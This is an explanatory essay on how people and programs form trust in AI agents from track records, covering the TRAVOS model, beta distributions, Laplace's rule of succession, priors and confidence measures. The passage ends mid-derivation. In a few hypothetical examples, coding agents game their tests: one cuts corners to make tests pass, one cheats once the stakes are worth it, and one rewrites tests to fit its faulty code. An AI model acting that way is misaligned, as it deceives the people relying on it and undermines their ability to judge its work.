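# How trust in artificial decision makers builds up from repeated evidence

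## What it means to trust a decision maker, and what counts as evidence

An artificial decision maker is a machine or program whose choices someone else depends on. Examples include a controller that holds the temperature in a chemical plant and a language-model agent that edits a company's code. The people who depend on these systems can seldom understand them well enough to predict the next decision. But they can watch how the decisions turn out, and their trust grows or shrinks with the results. Engineers and psychologists have studied this process since the 1980s. Computer scientists joined them in the 1990s, when programs began to need ways to decide which other programs to rely on.

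Suppose a programmer starts to use Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on her machine. She sets it to ask her permission before each action. (Since August 2026, new sessions on several plans start with an automated check instead of these prompts by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).) In the first week she reads every proposed change before she approves it. By the tenth week she reads few of them. This drift is common. According to Anthropic's usage figures in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%.

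The programmer is the truster because she depends on a decision, and the coding agent is the trustee because it makes that decision. An episode is a task that she gives the agent and whose outcome she can judge as a success or a failure. The agent's track record consists of the successes and failures she has seen or heard about from others. If the record after nine weeks is 57 successes and 3 failures, she has to judge what those sixty episodes justify expecting from the next one.

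### Two definitions of trust

In *Trust*, a collection of essays by social scientists, Gambetta (1988) treated trust as a level of subjective probability. Computer scientists took up the idea because a program can calculate with a probability. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) adapted it for a model of the same name, which one software agent uses to work out how far to trust another. It defines trust as the probability that one agent assigns to another performing a particular action. The truster makes this estimate before it can monitor the action, and the action affects what the truster will do.

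*Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources* (Teacy, 2006) explains each clause of this definition with everyday examples. Trust concerns a particular action, so we can trust a person to pick up a pen without trusting them to run the country. It is subjective because it depends on the evidence the truster has. Two programmers with different experience of the same coding agent can therefore hold different estimates without either having made a mistake. Trust also comes before the outcome is known, so "I trust that you have brushed your teeth" makes sense only from someone who has not looked. Finally, it concerns actions that matter to the truster's own choices, so a person who will never use the coding agent has no occasion to trust it in this sense.

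*Trust in automation*, a review by the engineers Lee and See of research on how people use automatic systems, instead defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability means that the person stands to lose something if the agent fails. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) still quotes this definition, though it acknowledges that researchers on human-robot interaction have not agreed on what trust is.

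Both definitions require that the truster does not yet know the outcome and that the outcome matters to her, but they disagree about what sort of thing trust is. Lee and See borrow a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude, which is an evaluation of one's beliefs that includes feeling. Gambetta's probability is a belief, one step earlier in the chain. The programmer might judge that the agent will succeed 95 times in 100 and still feel uneasy about leaving it alone. Her trust is 0.95 by Gambetta's definition, which leaves out the unease that Lee and See would include. We will call the truster's estimate of the probability that the trustee will succeed next time her "trust level". A track record bears directly on the trust level. It also affects the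 attitude, but so does everything else that influences how a person feels about a machine.

Is the number enough by itself? Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argued that it is not. They were answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that talk of trust adds nothing to an analysis of commercial risk. If trust were only a subjective probability, they replied, Williamson would be right and the word would be redundant. But a probability has grounds, which are beliefs about the trustee's competence, willingness, persistence and so on, and the grounds affect what the truster does. Two programmers may both expect a coding agent to fail one time in twenty. One puts the failures down to ignorance of the company's code and gives the agent better documentation. Her colleague thinks that the agent cuts corners to make tests pass, and locks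 the tests. A bare 0.95 cannot explain the difference. This seems right as far as it goes, though it leaves the number useful for the narrower job of deciding whether to hand over the next task. (Some philosophers press a more radical objection, that a person can rely on a machine but never trust it.)

### Where the definitions come from

The attitude definition belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In the 1970s, Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it governs how they deal with each other. Researchers studied this idea in laboratories and workplaces from the 1980s onward, and Lee and See's review summarizes the results. The trusters in this research are people, such as pilots and paper mill operators.

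The other tradition, computational trust, developed in the 1990s around multi-agent systems. An agent is a program that acts on its own in some environment to meet the objectives its designers gave it. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, often with different owners and conflicting goals, that have to interact to get their work done. Teacy and colleagues had in mind the Grid, a scheme for pooling computers and data across many organisations. A program on the Grid might need a service at short notice from an unfamiliar provider, with no person available to vet it. The provider might be unable to deliver, or might gain more by not delivering. The truster is also a program, and it needs an explicit rule for turning evidence into a trust level.

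Computational models specify what a truster should conclude from a given record if certain assumptions hold, while human-factors experiments show what people actually conclude.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude or estimate held by the truster, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. TRAVOS represents trustworthiness as the probability, between 0 and 1, that the trustee will do what it has undertaken to do. A trustee with a value of 0.5 breaks half its contracts. The truster cannot observe this probability and can only estimate it. Teacy and colleagues define this probability for a pair of agents rather than for the trustee alone, because a provider may put more effort into serving one customer than another. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the trustee's decision, whatever the truster's attitude to it.

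Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the other two. Suppose three programmers work at the same company. Ana is convinced that a new coding agent is excellent, but it is poor and company rules keep her from using it, so there is only trust. Ben could use an agent that almost never fails, but he distrusts it and writes everything by hand, so there is only trustworthiness. Chris rightly thinks his agent is bad, but he ships what it produces because he has a deadline on Friday, so there is only reliance.

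Chris's position is plausible. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), researchers interviewed students and had them think aloud while they weighed answers from human experts and AI systems. The students trusted the experts more but relied more on the AI, because it was easy to reach and they could ask it things anonymously. A study of this kind can show that people's trust and reliance can differ, and suggest why, but it can't measure how often this happens. For designers, it also suggests that making an AI system more accurate may do little to reduce overreliance if people use it for convenience.

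*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that when a person and an AI system agree, an observer cannot tell from the person's acceptance of the advice whether she relied on it. If the coding agent proposes exactly the edit that the programmer was about to make, her approval is weak evidence of how much she depends on the agent.

Trust also comes in degrees, while a decision to rely is usually a yes or no. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe a threshold, where the truster hands over a task only if their trust is high enough given the risk and their appetite for it. Gambetta similarly wrote that calling someone trustworthy means judging the probability "high enough" for us to consider cooperating with them. *Can We See It?*, a chapter in an open textbook on trust, describes trust as like a probability while we reason about it and a yes or no once we decide. The same level of trust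 can therefore lead someone to rely on a system on one occasion and refuse to on another, when more is at stake. Lee and See add that reliance on real automation is often more graded than a yes or no, since a system may have many modes and an operator can engage only some of them.

### Calibration, overtrust and distrust

Calibration is how closely a truster's trust matches the trustee's reliability. In Lee and See's terms, overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. If the coding agent succeeds at 80% of a certain kind of task, the programmer overtrusts it by expecting 95% and distrusts it by expecting 60%. Distrust in this technical sense doesn't imply hostility. Castelfranchi and Falcone use the word closer to its everyday meaning, which includes suspicion of someone and not just a low expectation of success.

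Trusting an automated system too much or too little can cause harm. Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. They also describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, distrusted automatic controllers and rejected them, losing much of the potential benefit. One accident does not establish overtrust, though. A truster who correctly expects a trustee to succeed 99 times in 100 is still well calibrated when it fails, so judging calibration requires a series of episodes.

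A person's trust can also be right on average without distinguishing good agents from bad ones. Lee and See use the term "poor resolution" for cases where large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. A manager who expects every agent on the market to succeed about 90% of the time has this problem, but it will not show up if the agent she uses does succeed 90% of the time.

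### Conditional and qualified

Trust is conditional when it holds only for stated tasks, circumstances and versions of the trustee. The programmer may let the agent write tests without reading them but still review every change to the code that handles payments. When Anthropic replaces the underlying model, she may start reading the tests again. Lee and See call this specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it follows the capabilities of separate functions and modes, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes from one moment to the next. TRAVOS applies the same idea by limiting each record to episodes in which the trustee had similar obligations.

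Trust is qualified when it falls short of certainty and the truster will withdraw it on new evidence. The programmer expects about nineteen in twenty test-writing tasks to go well, keeps a copy of the old code in case one doesn't, and will go back to reading everything if several go wrong in a row. The word has a precedent in Ed Gerck's definition of trust. *Building Knowledge Graphs About Political Agents in the Age of Misinformation* (2019) quotes him as defining trust as what an observer knows about an entity and can rely on "to a qualified extent". The paper takes that phrase to specify which behaviour the trust covers, which is closer to "conditional" as used here. Trust can be conditional without being qualified, or qualified without being conditional. For example, someone may be certain that a pocket calculator adds whole numbers correctly and have no opinion about how it rounds, in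 which case their trust is conditional but hardly qualified.

### What counts as evidence

Counting successes requires a definition of success. In TRAVOS, an episode succeeds if the trustee fulfils its obligations as the truster sees them, though the other party may see the same episode differently. The model records each episode as a 1 or a 0, which Teacy and colleagues admit is a simplification. Whether this is a problem depends on what the truster cares about. In their example, the trustee has to fetch a pint of milk by eight o'clock. A yes or no fully describes the outcome if the truster cares only about having the milk by then, but it leaves out information if the truster also cares about price or freshness.

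The size of an episode is also a choice. A coding agent may run forty commands in one task. If the task ends in broken code, the programmer might record thirty-nine successes and one failure by counting commands, or a single failure by counting tasks. Both counts are valid, but they measure different things, and she should not use the command count to predict whether her next task will succeed. Her approval of an action is not an outcome either. Clicking "yes" records that she let the action go ahead, and the result comes later, perhaps much later if the fault is subtle.

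A track record is also only one kind of evidence. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust in automation into performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works, and whether its method suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The 57 and 3 are evidence of performance. People infer one kind from another, as when they take a run of good results as a sign of a sound method. Lee and See report that trust based on several grounds tends to be stable, and that trust based on reliability alone is more fragile than trust that comes with an understanding of the trustee's motives. Castelfranchi and Falcone insist that beliefs about a trustee come from reasoning, stereotypes and other people's reports as well as from experience. Teacy accepts that such sources can matter but holds that past behaviour is perhaps the best indicator. A program that deals with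 strangers may have little other evidence, because it cannot inspect their workings or motives.

Gambetta identified a difficulty in getting evidence about whom to trust. Trust, he wrote, is "predicated not on evidence but on the lack of contrary evidence". According to *Socio-inspired ICT* (2013), one of his reasons for extending trust before the evidence is available was that otherwise we never find out whether the other party deserved it. A truster who refuses every time gets no evidence and so cannot correct a mistaken distrust. The programmer in her first week avoided this problem by letting the agent do the work but reading each change before it could do damage, which let her collect evidence at very little risk. This works only for a truster who can check the work and has the time to do so.

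## From a track record to a trust level

The programmer whose coding agent has 57 successes and 3 failures wants to know how likely it is to get the next task right. She cannot deduce this from the record alone, since even an agent that has succeeded at sixty tasks may fail at the next. She also needs four premises to make a prediction.

1. The episodes are alike. The next task resembles the earlier ones in everything that affects whether the agent succeeds. If all sixty were test-writing tasks and the next is a change to the payment code, this premise is false.
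2. She has observed the outcomes correctly. A subtle bug that she never notices enters the record as a success, and she will miss more of them once she stops reading the agent's changes. Part of the record may also come from other people, who can be mistaken or dishonest.
3. Each outcome is a success or a failure. She has to file a half-finished task under one of the two, and a failure that cost ten minutes counts the same as one that cost a week.
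4. The agent has a fixed success rate. Its probability of succeeding is the same in every episode, including the next, and one result does not change the chances of another. This premise fails if the developer replaces the underlying model, or if the agent behaves well only until a task comes along that makes cheating worthwhile.

If all four hold, the proportion of successes so far is a guide to the probability of success next time, and it becomes a better guide as the record grows. But she shouldn't simply use that proportion, 0.95, as her trust level. The same method would have given her a trust level of 1 after a single successful task, and nobody should be certain of an agent after one task.

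### The problem behind TRAVOS

TRAVOS (Trust and Reputation model for Agent-based Virtual OrganisationS) replaces the raw proportion with a more cautious estimate. Luke Teacy, Jigar Patel, Nicholas Jennings and Michael Luck developed it at the University of Southampton. *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel et al., 2005) gives an early account of the model.

A virtual organisation is a coalition of software agents with different owners, which forms when no single agent can solve a problem or supply a resource. In an example from Teacy, one agent sees a market for a package of text messaging, video streaming, web content and phone calls, but can supply only the text messaging. It gets a list of possible partners from a directory, invites them to bid, and weighs each bidder's price against how far it trusts that bidder to deliver. The same agent then manages the coalition.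 If a partner later seems to break its contract, the agent decides whether a breach happened and who was to blame. It adds the result to the track record it keeps of its partners and looks for a replacement.

Teacy and colleagues set three requirements for a trust model in this setting. It must give each potential partner a value that allows comparisons, even if the truster has never dealt with that partner. It must show how confident the truster can be in that value. And it must not take other agents' reports at face value, because a competitor may lie. TRAVOS has a separate measure of confidence and discounts reports from sources that have proved inaccurate. The part that turns the truster's own experience into a trust level is simpler and depends on the four premises above. Among other things, the model assumes that the trustee's behaviour does not change over time, which Teacy and colleagues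 call unsafe in many cases.

### The beta distribution

Suppose the programmer marks every possible success rate, from 0 to 1, along a horizontal line. She then draws a curve above the line, and its height at each point shows how plausible she finds that rate. Before she has seen the agent act, she has no reason to favour one rate over another, so the curve is flat. Statisticians call this starting curve a prior, and a flat one a uniform prior.

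Now the agent completes a task. This result had a 90% chance if the agent's success rate is 0.9, but only a 10% chance if the rate is 0.1. So she multiplies the height of the curve at each point by the success rate at that point, which tilts the curve up towards the right. After a failure, she multiplies each height by one minus the rate, which lowers the curve on the right. As the episodes add up, the curve, which belongs to the family of beta distributions, forms a narrowing hump around the proportion of successes.

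In symbols, after m successes and n failures the height of the curve at a success rate p is proportional to

pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ

Two numbers, α and β, fix the shape of a beta distribution. By convention the exponents are α − 1 and β − 1, so a truster who starts from a flat curve has

α = m + 1 and β = n + 1

The trust level τ is the average success rate under the curve, with each rate weighted by its plausibility:

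τ = ∫ p · pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ over that range is a!b!/(a + b + 1)!, and after cancelling we get

τ = (m + 1)/(m + n + 2) = α/(α + β)

For the programmer, α is 58 and β is 4, so her trust level is 58/62, or about 0.935. Her curve peaks at 0.95, the raw proportion. Its average is lower because the curve has a longer tail on the left, where the true rate has more room to differ from 0.95.

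The trust level τ is the average of the curve rather than its peak because, as Teacy shows, the average is all the truster needs to choose between courses of action. The expected value of handing over a task is τ times the value of a success plus (1 − τ) times the value of a failure. Suppose a success saves the programmer 30 minutes and a failure sets her back five hours. At a trust level of 0.935, using the agent saves her about nine minutes per task on average. She breaks even at 0.909. Two more failures in a row would lower her trust level to 0.906, and she would then do slightly better to write the code herself.

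Teacy's agent with the multimedia package uses the formula to choose its partners. Its three phone-call providers have records of 17 successes and 5 failures (a trust level of 0.75), 2 and 15 (0.16), and 18 and 5 (0.76), so it picks the third. For web content, one candidate has 18 successes and 11 failures (0.61), and another has 3 successes and no failures (0.80). The second has the higher trust level, but TRAVOS uses its confidence measure to flag that three episodes are too few, and the agent asks others about that provider before choosing.

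Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail had used the same formula before TRAVOS, in their Beta Reputation System of 2002. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that negotiate with each other repeatedly. Each agent reads the public transcript and counts the events that are evidence for or against trusting each of the others. Ordinary code then computes the trust levels from these counts, starting with a uniform prior. The system gradually discounts old evidence, so no trust level can rise above 11/12, however good the record.

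### One episode at a time

Suppose a truster with a uniform prior sees a new agent succeed twice, fail once and then succeed again.

| Outcome | α | β | Trust level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | |
| Success | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | +0.167 |
| Success | 3 | 1 | 0.750 | +0.083 |
| Failure | 3 | 2 | 0.600 | −0.150 |
| Success | 4 | 2 | 0.667 | +0.067 |

Each of the three successes raises the trust level by less than the one before. The failure moves it further than the last success did, because by then the truster expected a success. Both effects follow from the formula, in which a success raises the trust level by (1 − τ)/(α + β + 1) and a failure lowers it by τ/(α + β + 1). The numerator measures how surprising the outcome was. The denominator grows by one with every episode, so an equally surprising outcome changes the trust level less when the record is longer.

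By the sixtieth episode, each new result changes the programmer's trust level only slightly. One more success would raise it from 0.935 to 0.937, while one more failure would lower it to 0.921. The formula adds one to a count in either case, and the failure has about fourteen times the effect only because she expects it less. She thinks a small rise very likely and a larger fall unlikely, and the two balance exactly. On average she therefore expects no change, because if she expected a rise, she should already have raised her trust level.

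The order of the outcomes does not affect the final trust level. Statisticians call this property exchangeability, and Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, illustrates it with the sequence success, failure, success, success. Under a uniform prior, the probability of this sequence is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. The sequence in the table has the same probability, 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. TRAVOS therefore stores only two counts for each trustee. If the success rate is fixed, nothing else in the history could improve the estimate.

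But suppose the programmer's three failures all happened last week. The formula still gives her 0.935, the same as if they had all happened in her first week with the agent. The dates of the failures are evidence that something has changed, so she would be right to worry, but a truster who keeps only the counts loses that evidence.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The formula is more than two centuries older than TRAVOS. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked it out in the 1770s, and it became known as the rule of succession. If an event has happened on r of m occasions, the probability that it will happen next time is (r + 1)/(m + 2), which becomes (m + 1)/(m + 2) if it has happened every time. Laplace's most famous application of the rule is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). He put the start of history 5,000 years, or 1,826,213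 days, in the past and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow.

Critics have ridiculed this calculation ever since, but many of them left out Laplace's next sentence, in which he added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The rule covers only what to expect from repetition when we know nothing about the cause. Zabell reports that the English logician Augustus De Morgan similarly called the rule's results "merely minima" that other sources of knowledge could raise. De Morgan's view is too generous for artificial decision makers, since other knowledge can also lower the estimate. If the programmer finds out that her agent passed several tasks by rewriting the tests to fit its own faulty code, she should lower her estimate below 0.935.

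Laplace also saw that the rule needs a constant cause. He wrote that if someone changes the coin at every throw, past throws don't help predict future ones. The philosopher of science John Norton points out that the sunrise calculation also assumes that the sunrises are independent of each other. This means independent given the success rate. The truster doesn't know that rate, but all the episodes share it, so each result gives her evidence about it. When one mistake causes the next five, however, six failures provide little more evidence than one.

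The rule also gives the probability of a long run of successes. Under a uniform prior, if the first m episodes were all successes, the probability that every episode up to number N will be a success is (m + 1)/(N + 1). Suppose another programmer's agent has succeeded in all sixty of its tasks. The probability that it will succeed in the next one is 61/62, or about 98%. The probability that it will get through the next thousand without a failure is 61/1061, or less than 6%. The probability that it will never fail in an endless series of tasks is zero, however long its perfect record. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, describe how the biologist J. B. S. Haldane avoided this result by starting from a different prior. His approach suits someone who thinks that a program might be exactly correct, as a sorting routine can be, but it is harder to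 justify for a language-model agent.

Zabell cites the statistician R. A. Fisher's remark that the rule follows mathematically from its assumptions, so we can fault an application of it only by showing that the assumptions do not hold there. The assumptions that could fail include the four premises and the uniform prior.

### Choosing a starting point

A uniform prior gives every new trustee a trust level of one half. Laplace's defenders justified this by the principle of indifference, under which we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to prefer any of them. But the answer depends on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose a coding agent has to run forty commands to finish a task and fails if any of them goes wrong. If the programmer is indifferent about the success rate for tasks, she expects the first task to succeed with probability 1/2. That probability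 falls to 1/41, though she knows equally little, if she is instead indifferent about the success rate for single commands and they succeed or fail independently at that rate. Zabell concludes that alternatives are equally probable only when we judge them to be, which means the truster has to supply the prior.

TRAVOS allows other priors. The truster starts from different values of α and β and adds the successes and failures to them as before. The starting values act like imaginary episodes, and their sum is the weight of the prior. The following table compares three trusters who watch the same agent succeed in 80% of its tasks.

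| Starting point | Initial α and β | Before any episode | After 5 episodes | After 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 1 and 9 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.786 |
| Uniform | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.799 |
| Favourable | 9 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.802 |

After five episodes, the sceptic would use the agent for almost nothing, while the favourable truster would use it for a good deal. After 500, their trust levels differ by less than two percentage points. The trust level is an average of the starting estimate and the observed proportion, weighted for the sceptic by 10 and the number of episodes, respectively.

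The prior usually matters little in the long run, but there are two exceptions. The first is a truster with a very heavy prior. If the sceptic had started from 100 and 900, her trust level after 500 episodes would still be 0.33. The second is an agent that almost never fails. If the agent succeeds in all 500 episodes, the sceptic's trust level is 0.982 and the favourable truster's is 0.998. These levels are close, but the sceptic expects about 18 failures in the next thousand tasks, while the favourable truster expects about 2. If a single failure has serious consequences, they may still make opposite decisions.

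A sensible prior for a new AI system could come from the record of similar systems. Teacy's thesis extends TRAVOS to a second model, TRAVOS-C, which uses the behaviour of a group to assess a member about which the truster has little or no information. The model relies more on the group when its members have proved similar. If the last five versions of a coding agent all succeeded in 90% to 94% of tasks, a programmer has good reason to start with an estimate near 92% for the sixth and to give that estimate some weight. If their success rates ranged from 50% to 95%, she can infer much less about the sixth.

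She could also use the developer's test results, but the test tasks may differ from hers. She could keep the proportion of successes and shrink the count, so that 900 successes in 1,000 test tasks enter her calculation as 9 successes and 1 failure. This gives the favourable prior in the table. She has to judge how much to shrink the count, since no formula in TRAVOS determines it.

The type of task can also suggest a prior. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) deals with chains of language-model agents, where starting one agent before the previous one has finished can save time. The method bases its starting estimate on the kind of output the earlier agent produces. It is 0.9 if the agent always produces an output, 0.7 if it produces a list of varying length, and 0.5 if it produces something only under certain conditions. Each prior has a weight of just 2. From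 a start of 0.7, the sequence success, success, failure, success gives 0.80, 0.85, 0.68 and 0.73. A uniform prior, which starts at 0.5, ends at 0.67 after the same four episodes. The gap between the two estimates shrinks from 0.2 to less than 0.07, so a light prior of this kind gives a reasonable first guess that the data soon outweigh.

When the truster is a person, researchers can ask about her initial trust. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying whether people's trust in AI systems is calibrated, computes an initial trust score from a questionnaire and uses it to assign a base rate of 0.35, 0.55 or 0.75. It also fits a beta distribution, again with a prior weight of 2, to the user's acceptances and rejections of the system's output. This distribution estimates how likely the user is to accept the output, not how likely the output is to be right. In the questionnaire, greater concern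 about privacy and greater aversion to risk both raise the initial trust score, so a worried user can score as more trusting than a relaxed one.

A language model that acts as a truster may already have a prior from its training. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses the Trust Game to elicit such priors. In this game, one player invests money with another, who decides how much to return. The method feeds a model's answers back to it over repeated rounds, designed so that the answers converge to the model's prior. A developer who wants an agent to start from a uniform prior therefore can't assume it will do so by default.

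Some designers choose the prior to influence how trustees behave. An agent with a bad record can try to escape it by returning under a new name, which is known as whitewashing. Giorgos Zacharia and colleagues proposed in 1999 to give every newcomer the lowest possible trust level, so that a new name would never raise an agent's standing. Teacy objects that this is unfair to honest newcomers, who may never get the chance to establish themselves. It is also less accurate, because the starting value no longer reflects how newcomers usually behave. He prefers to estimate newcomers' usual behaviour from that of similar agents.

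### What success and failure leave out

Suppose two coding agents both have 57 successes and 3 failures, which gives each a trust level of 0.935. One agent's failures were programs that would not compile, and the programmer fixed each of them in ten minutes. The other agent deleted files, and she needed a day to restore them after each failure. She can account for the difference by estimating the average harm from a failure separately for each agent when she decides whether to hand over a task. But she would be basing each estimate on three cases, and if the worst failures are rare, she may not have seen one yet.

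When the quality of a result matters, as with the freshness of a pint of milk, the programmer could record a half-right task as half a success and half a failure, since α and β need not be whole numbers. But an agent with ten half-successes would then have the same α and β as one with five complete successes and five complete failures, although the first is consistently mediocre and the second is unpredictable.

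TRAVOS-C goes further by using measured quantities, such as the delivery time of a service. It estimates both the average and the spread of a trustee's results, so it can tell a provider that always takes about three days from one that takes either one day or five. This requires more computation, because the truster can no longer just add one to a count, and the model has to approximate its answers by drawing many random samples.

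The programmer could also use more than two categories, such as success, minor failure and serious failure. The uniform prior then adds one imaginary episode to each category. With 57 successes, 3 minor failures and no serious ones, the estimates are 58/63, 4/63 and 1/63. Her estimate for success has dropped from 0.935 to 0.921 only because she split failure into two kinds. She also puts the chance of a serious failure, the outcome she most needs to know about, at 1.6%. She has never seen one, so that figure comes entirely from the prior.

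## How much evidence is enough

Suppose one coding agent has 2 successes and no failures, a second has 8 successes and 2 failures, and a third has 74 successes and 24 failures. The rule of succession gives each of them a trust level of 0.75. But a truster knows far more about the agent with 98 episodes than about the one with two. An agent that succeeds only half the time has a one in four chance of getting its first two tasks right, but less than a one in a million chance of getting at least 74 right out of 98.

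The trust level doesn't show this difference because it is the average of a curve, and a wide curve can have the same average as a narrow one. The width affects how much new evidence changes the trust level. One more failure would lower the three trust levels to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.74.

### Confidence in TRAVOS

TRAVOS therefore gives each trust level a companion number, the confidence γ. Teacy and colleagues define it as the probability that the trustee's real success rate lies within a margin of error ε of the trust level. On the graph, it is the share of the area under the beta curve that falls between τ − ε and τ + ε:

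γ = ∫ pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ dp (from τ − ε to τ + ε) ÷ ∫ pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ dp (from 0 to 1)

With two successes and no failures, the share of the area to the left of any rate p is p³. If ε is 0.1, the range runs from 0.65 to 0.85, and γ is 0.85³ − 0.65³, or about 0.34. So the truster should think her estimate is more likely than not to be off by more than ten percentage points. Calculating γ for the other two records requires a computer or a table of the beta distribution.

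| Record | Trust level | Confidence γ (ε = 0.1) | Chance that the real success rate is below one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes, 0 failures | 0.75 | 0.34 | 12.5% |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 0.75 | 0.58 | 3.3% |
| 74 successes, 24 failures | 0.75 | 0.98 | less than 0.0001% |

A value of γ means little without its margin. The programmer whose agent has 57 successes and 3 failures has a confidence of 0.99 for a margin of ten percentage points either way, but only 0.48 for a margin of two. Because the width of the curve shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, halving the margin at the same confidence takes about four times as many episodes.

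A TRAVOS agent uses γ to decide whether its own experience is sufficient. Its designer sets a minimum confidence, θγ. The agent calculates τ and γ from its own episodes, and if γ is below the minimum, it asks other agents for more observations of the trustee. Otherwise it doesn't ask, because messages use resources and the answers may be misleading. For example, the web-content provider with three successes and no failures has a trust level of 0.80 but a γ of only 0.42 at a margin of 0.1, so an agent with a minimum above 0.42 would ask others about it.

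If the designer sets the minimum at 0.95 and the margin at 0.1, an agent needs 18 successes in a row before it stops asking about a trustee, or more than 90 episodes if successes and failures are evenly split. The definition of γ does not tie these settings to what the truster stands to lose. If the designer used the same settings for fetching a weather report and for moving money, the agent would collect too much evidence for the first task or too little for the second.

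### Certainty and conflicting evidence

Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, measure the strength of evidence in another way. Before any episode, the truster's curve is flat at a height of 1, and evidence pushes it up in some places and down in others. Their "certainty" is half the total area between the curve f and the flat line:

c = ½ ∫ |f(p) − 1| dp (from 0 to 1)

Certainty is zero when the truster has no evidence and approaches 1 as the curve narrows to a spike. The three agents with a trust level of 0.75 have certainties of 0.38, 0.52 and 0.78.

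Wang and Singh wanted a measure of certainty that falls when the evidence conflicts. Their measure gives 0.54 for four successes and no failures, but only 0.29 for two successes and two failures. An earlier measure by Audun Jøsang depends only on the number of episodes and gives 0.80 in both cases. It seems right that the mixed record should count for less, because it leaves a wide range of middling success rates plausible, while a unanimous record concentrates the curve near one end of the scale.

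TRAVOS's confidence value, γ, also responds to conflict. At a margin of 0.1, it falls from 0.50 for the unanimous record to 0.37 for the split one. Certainty measures how far the truster has moved from complete ignorance and requires no choice of margin, whereas γ is the probability that her estimate is within the chosen margin of the truth. With no evidence, certainty is 0 but γ is 0.2, because a fifth of the area under the flat curve lies within 0.1 of the starting estimate.

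Neither number measures how good the trustee is. Fifty successes and fifty failures give a certainty of about 0.76, which is higher than for four straight successes, so a truster can be fairly certain that an agent succeeds only about half the time. Wang and Singh split certainty into belief and disbelief in proportion to the successes and failures. A record of eight successes and two failures becomes 0.42 belief, 0.10 disbelief and 0.48 uncertainty. This distinguishes a provider that everyone knows to be bad from one that nobody knows, although a cautious truster might refuse both.

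### What the truster stands to lose

How much evidence is enough depends on what the truster will do with it. The programmer's break-even point of 0.909, with 30 minutes to gain and five hours to lose, is one case of a general rule. For a gain B, a loss L and a probability of success p, relying pays on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means when

p > L/(B + L)

If a failure loses 9 times as much as a success gains, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. If it loses 99 times as much, the threshold is 0.99. The programmer's agent, with a trust level of 0.935, meets the first threshold but not the second. The agent would have to succeed at another 339 tasks without a failure to raise her trust above 0.99.

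A new agent with a clean record could get there sooner. Under a uniform prior, 9 straight successes take the trust level above 0.9, and 99 take it above 0.99. In general, the number of straight successes needed is about equal to the ratio of the loss to the gain. This rule depends heavily on the prior. The sceptic from the previous section, who starts from α = 1 and β = 9, needs 81 straight successes to pass 0.9 and 891 to pass 0.99.

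The inequality contains p but no measure of confidence, which is correct for a single task. If the threshold is 0.7, the agent with two episodes and the agent with 98 are equally good choices for the next task, because the truster expects each to succeed with probability 0.75.

Confidence matters when a manager is about to commit to more than one task. Suppose she has the same threshold and wants to hand over a thousand tasks at once. There is a 34% chance that the agent with two episodes has a real success rate below 0.7, in which case she would probably lose overall. For the agent with 98 episodes, the chance is about 13%.

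Confidence also affects whether a trial is worthwhile. If the manager first gives ten tasks to the agent with two episodes, four failures would take its trust level below 0.7, and the chance of at least that many is 29%. The trial could therefore save her from a bad decision. The agent with 98 episodes would have to fail nine of the ten tasks to change her mind, which is very unlikely, so a trial would almost certainly make no difference. TRAVOS's fixed minimum for γ is a rough substitute for this reasoning, because the value of further evidence depends on the chance that it changes what the truster does.

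### Failures that have not happened yet

When a failure is very costly, the threshold is close to 1, and the only records worth considering contain few failures or none. A clean record of n episodes cannot show that the failure rate is zero, but it can rule out high rates. If the agent fails with probability q, it gets through n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. We can ask which value of q would make a clean run that long a 5% event:

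(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

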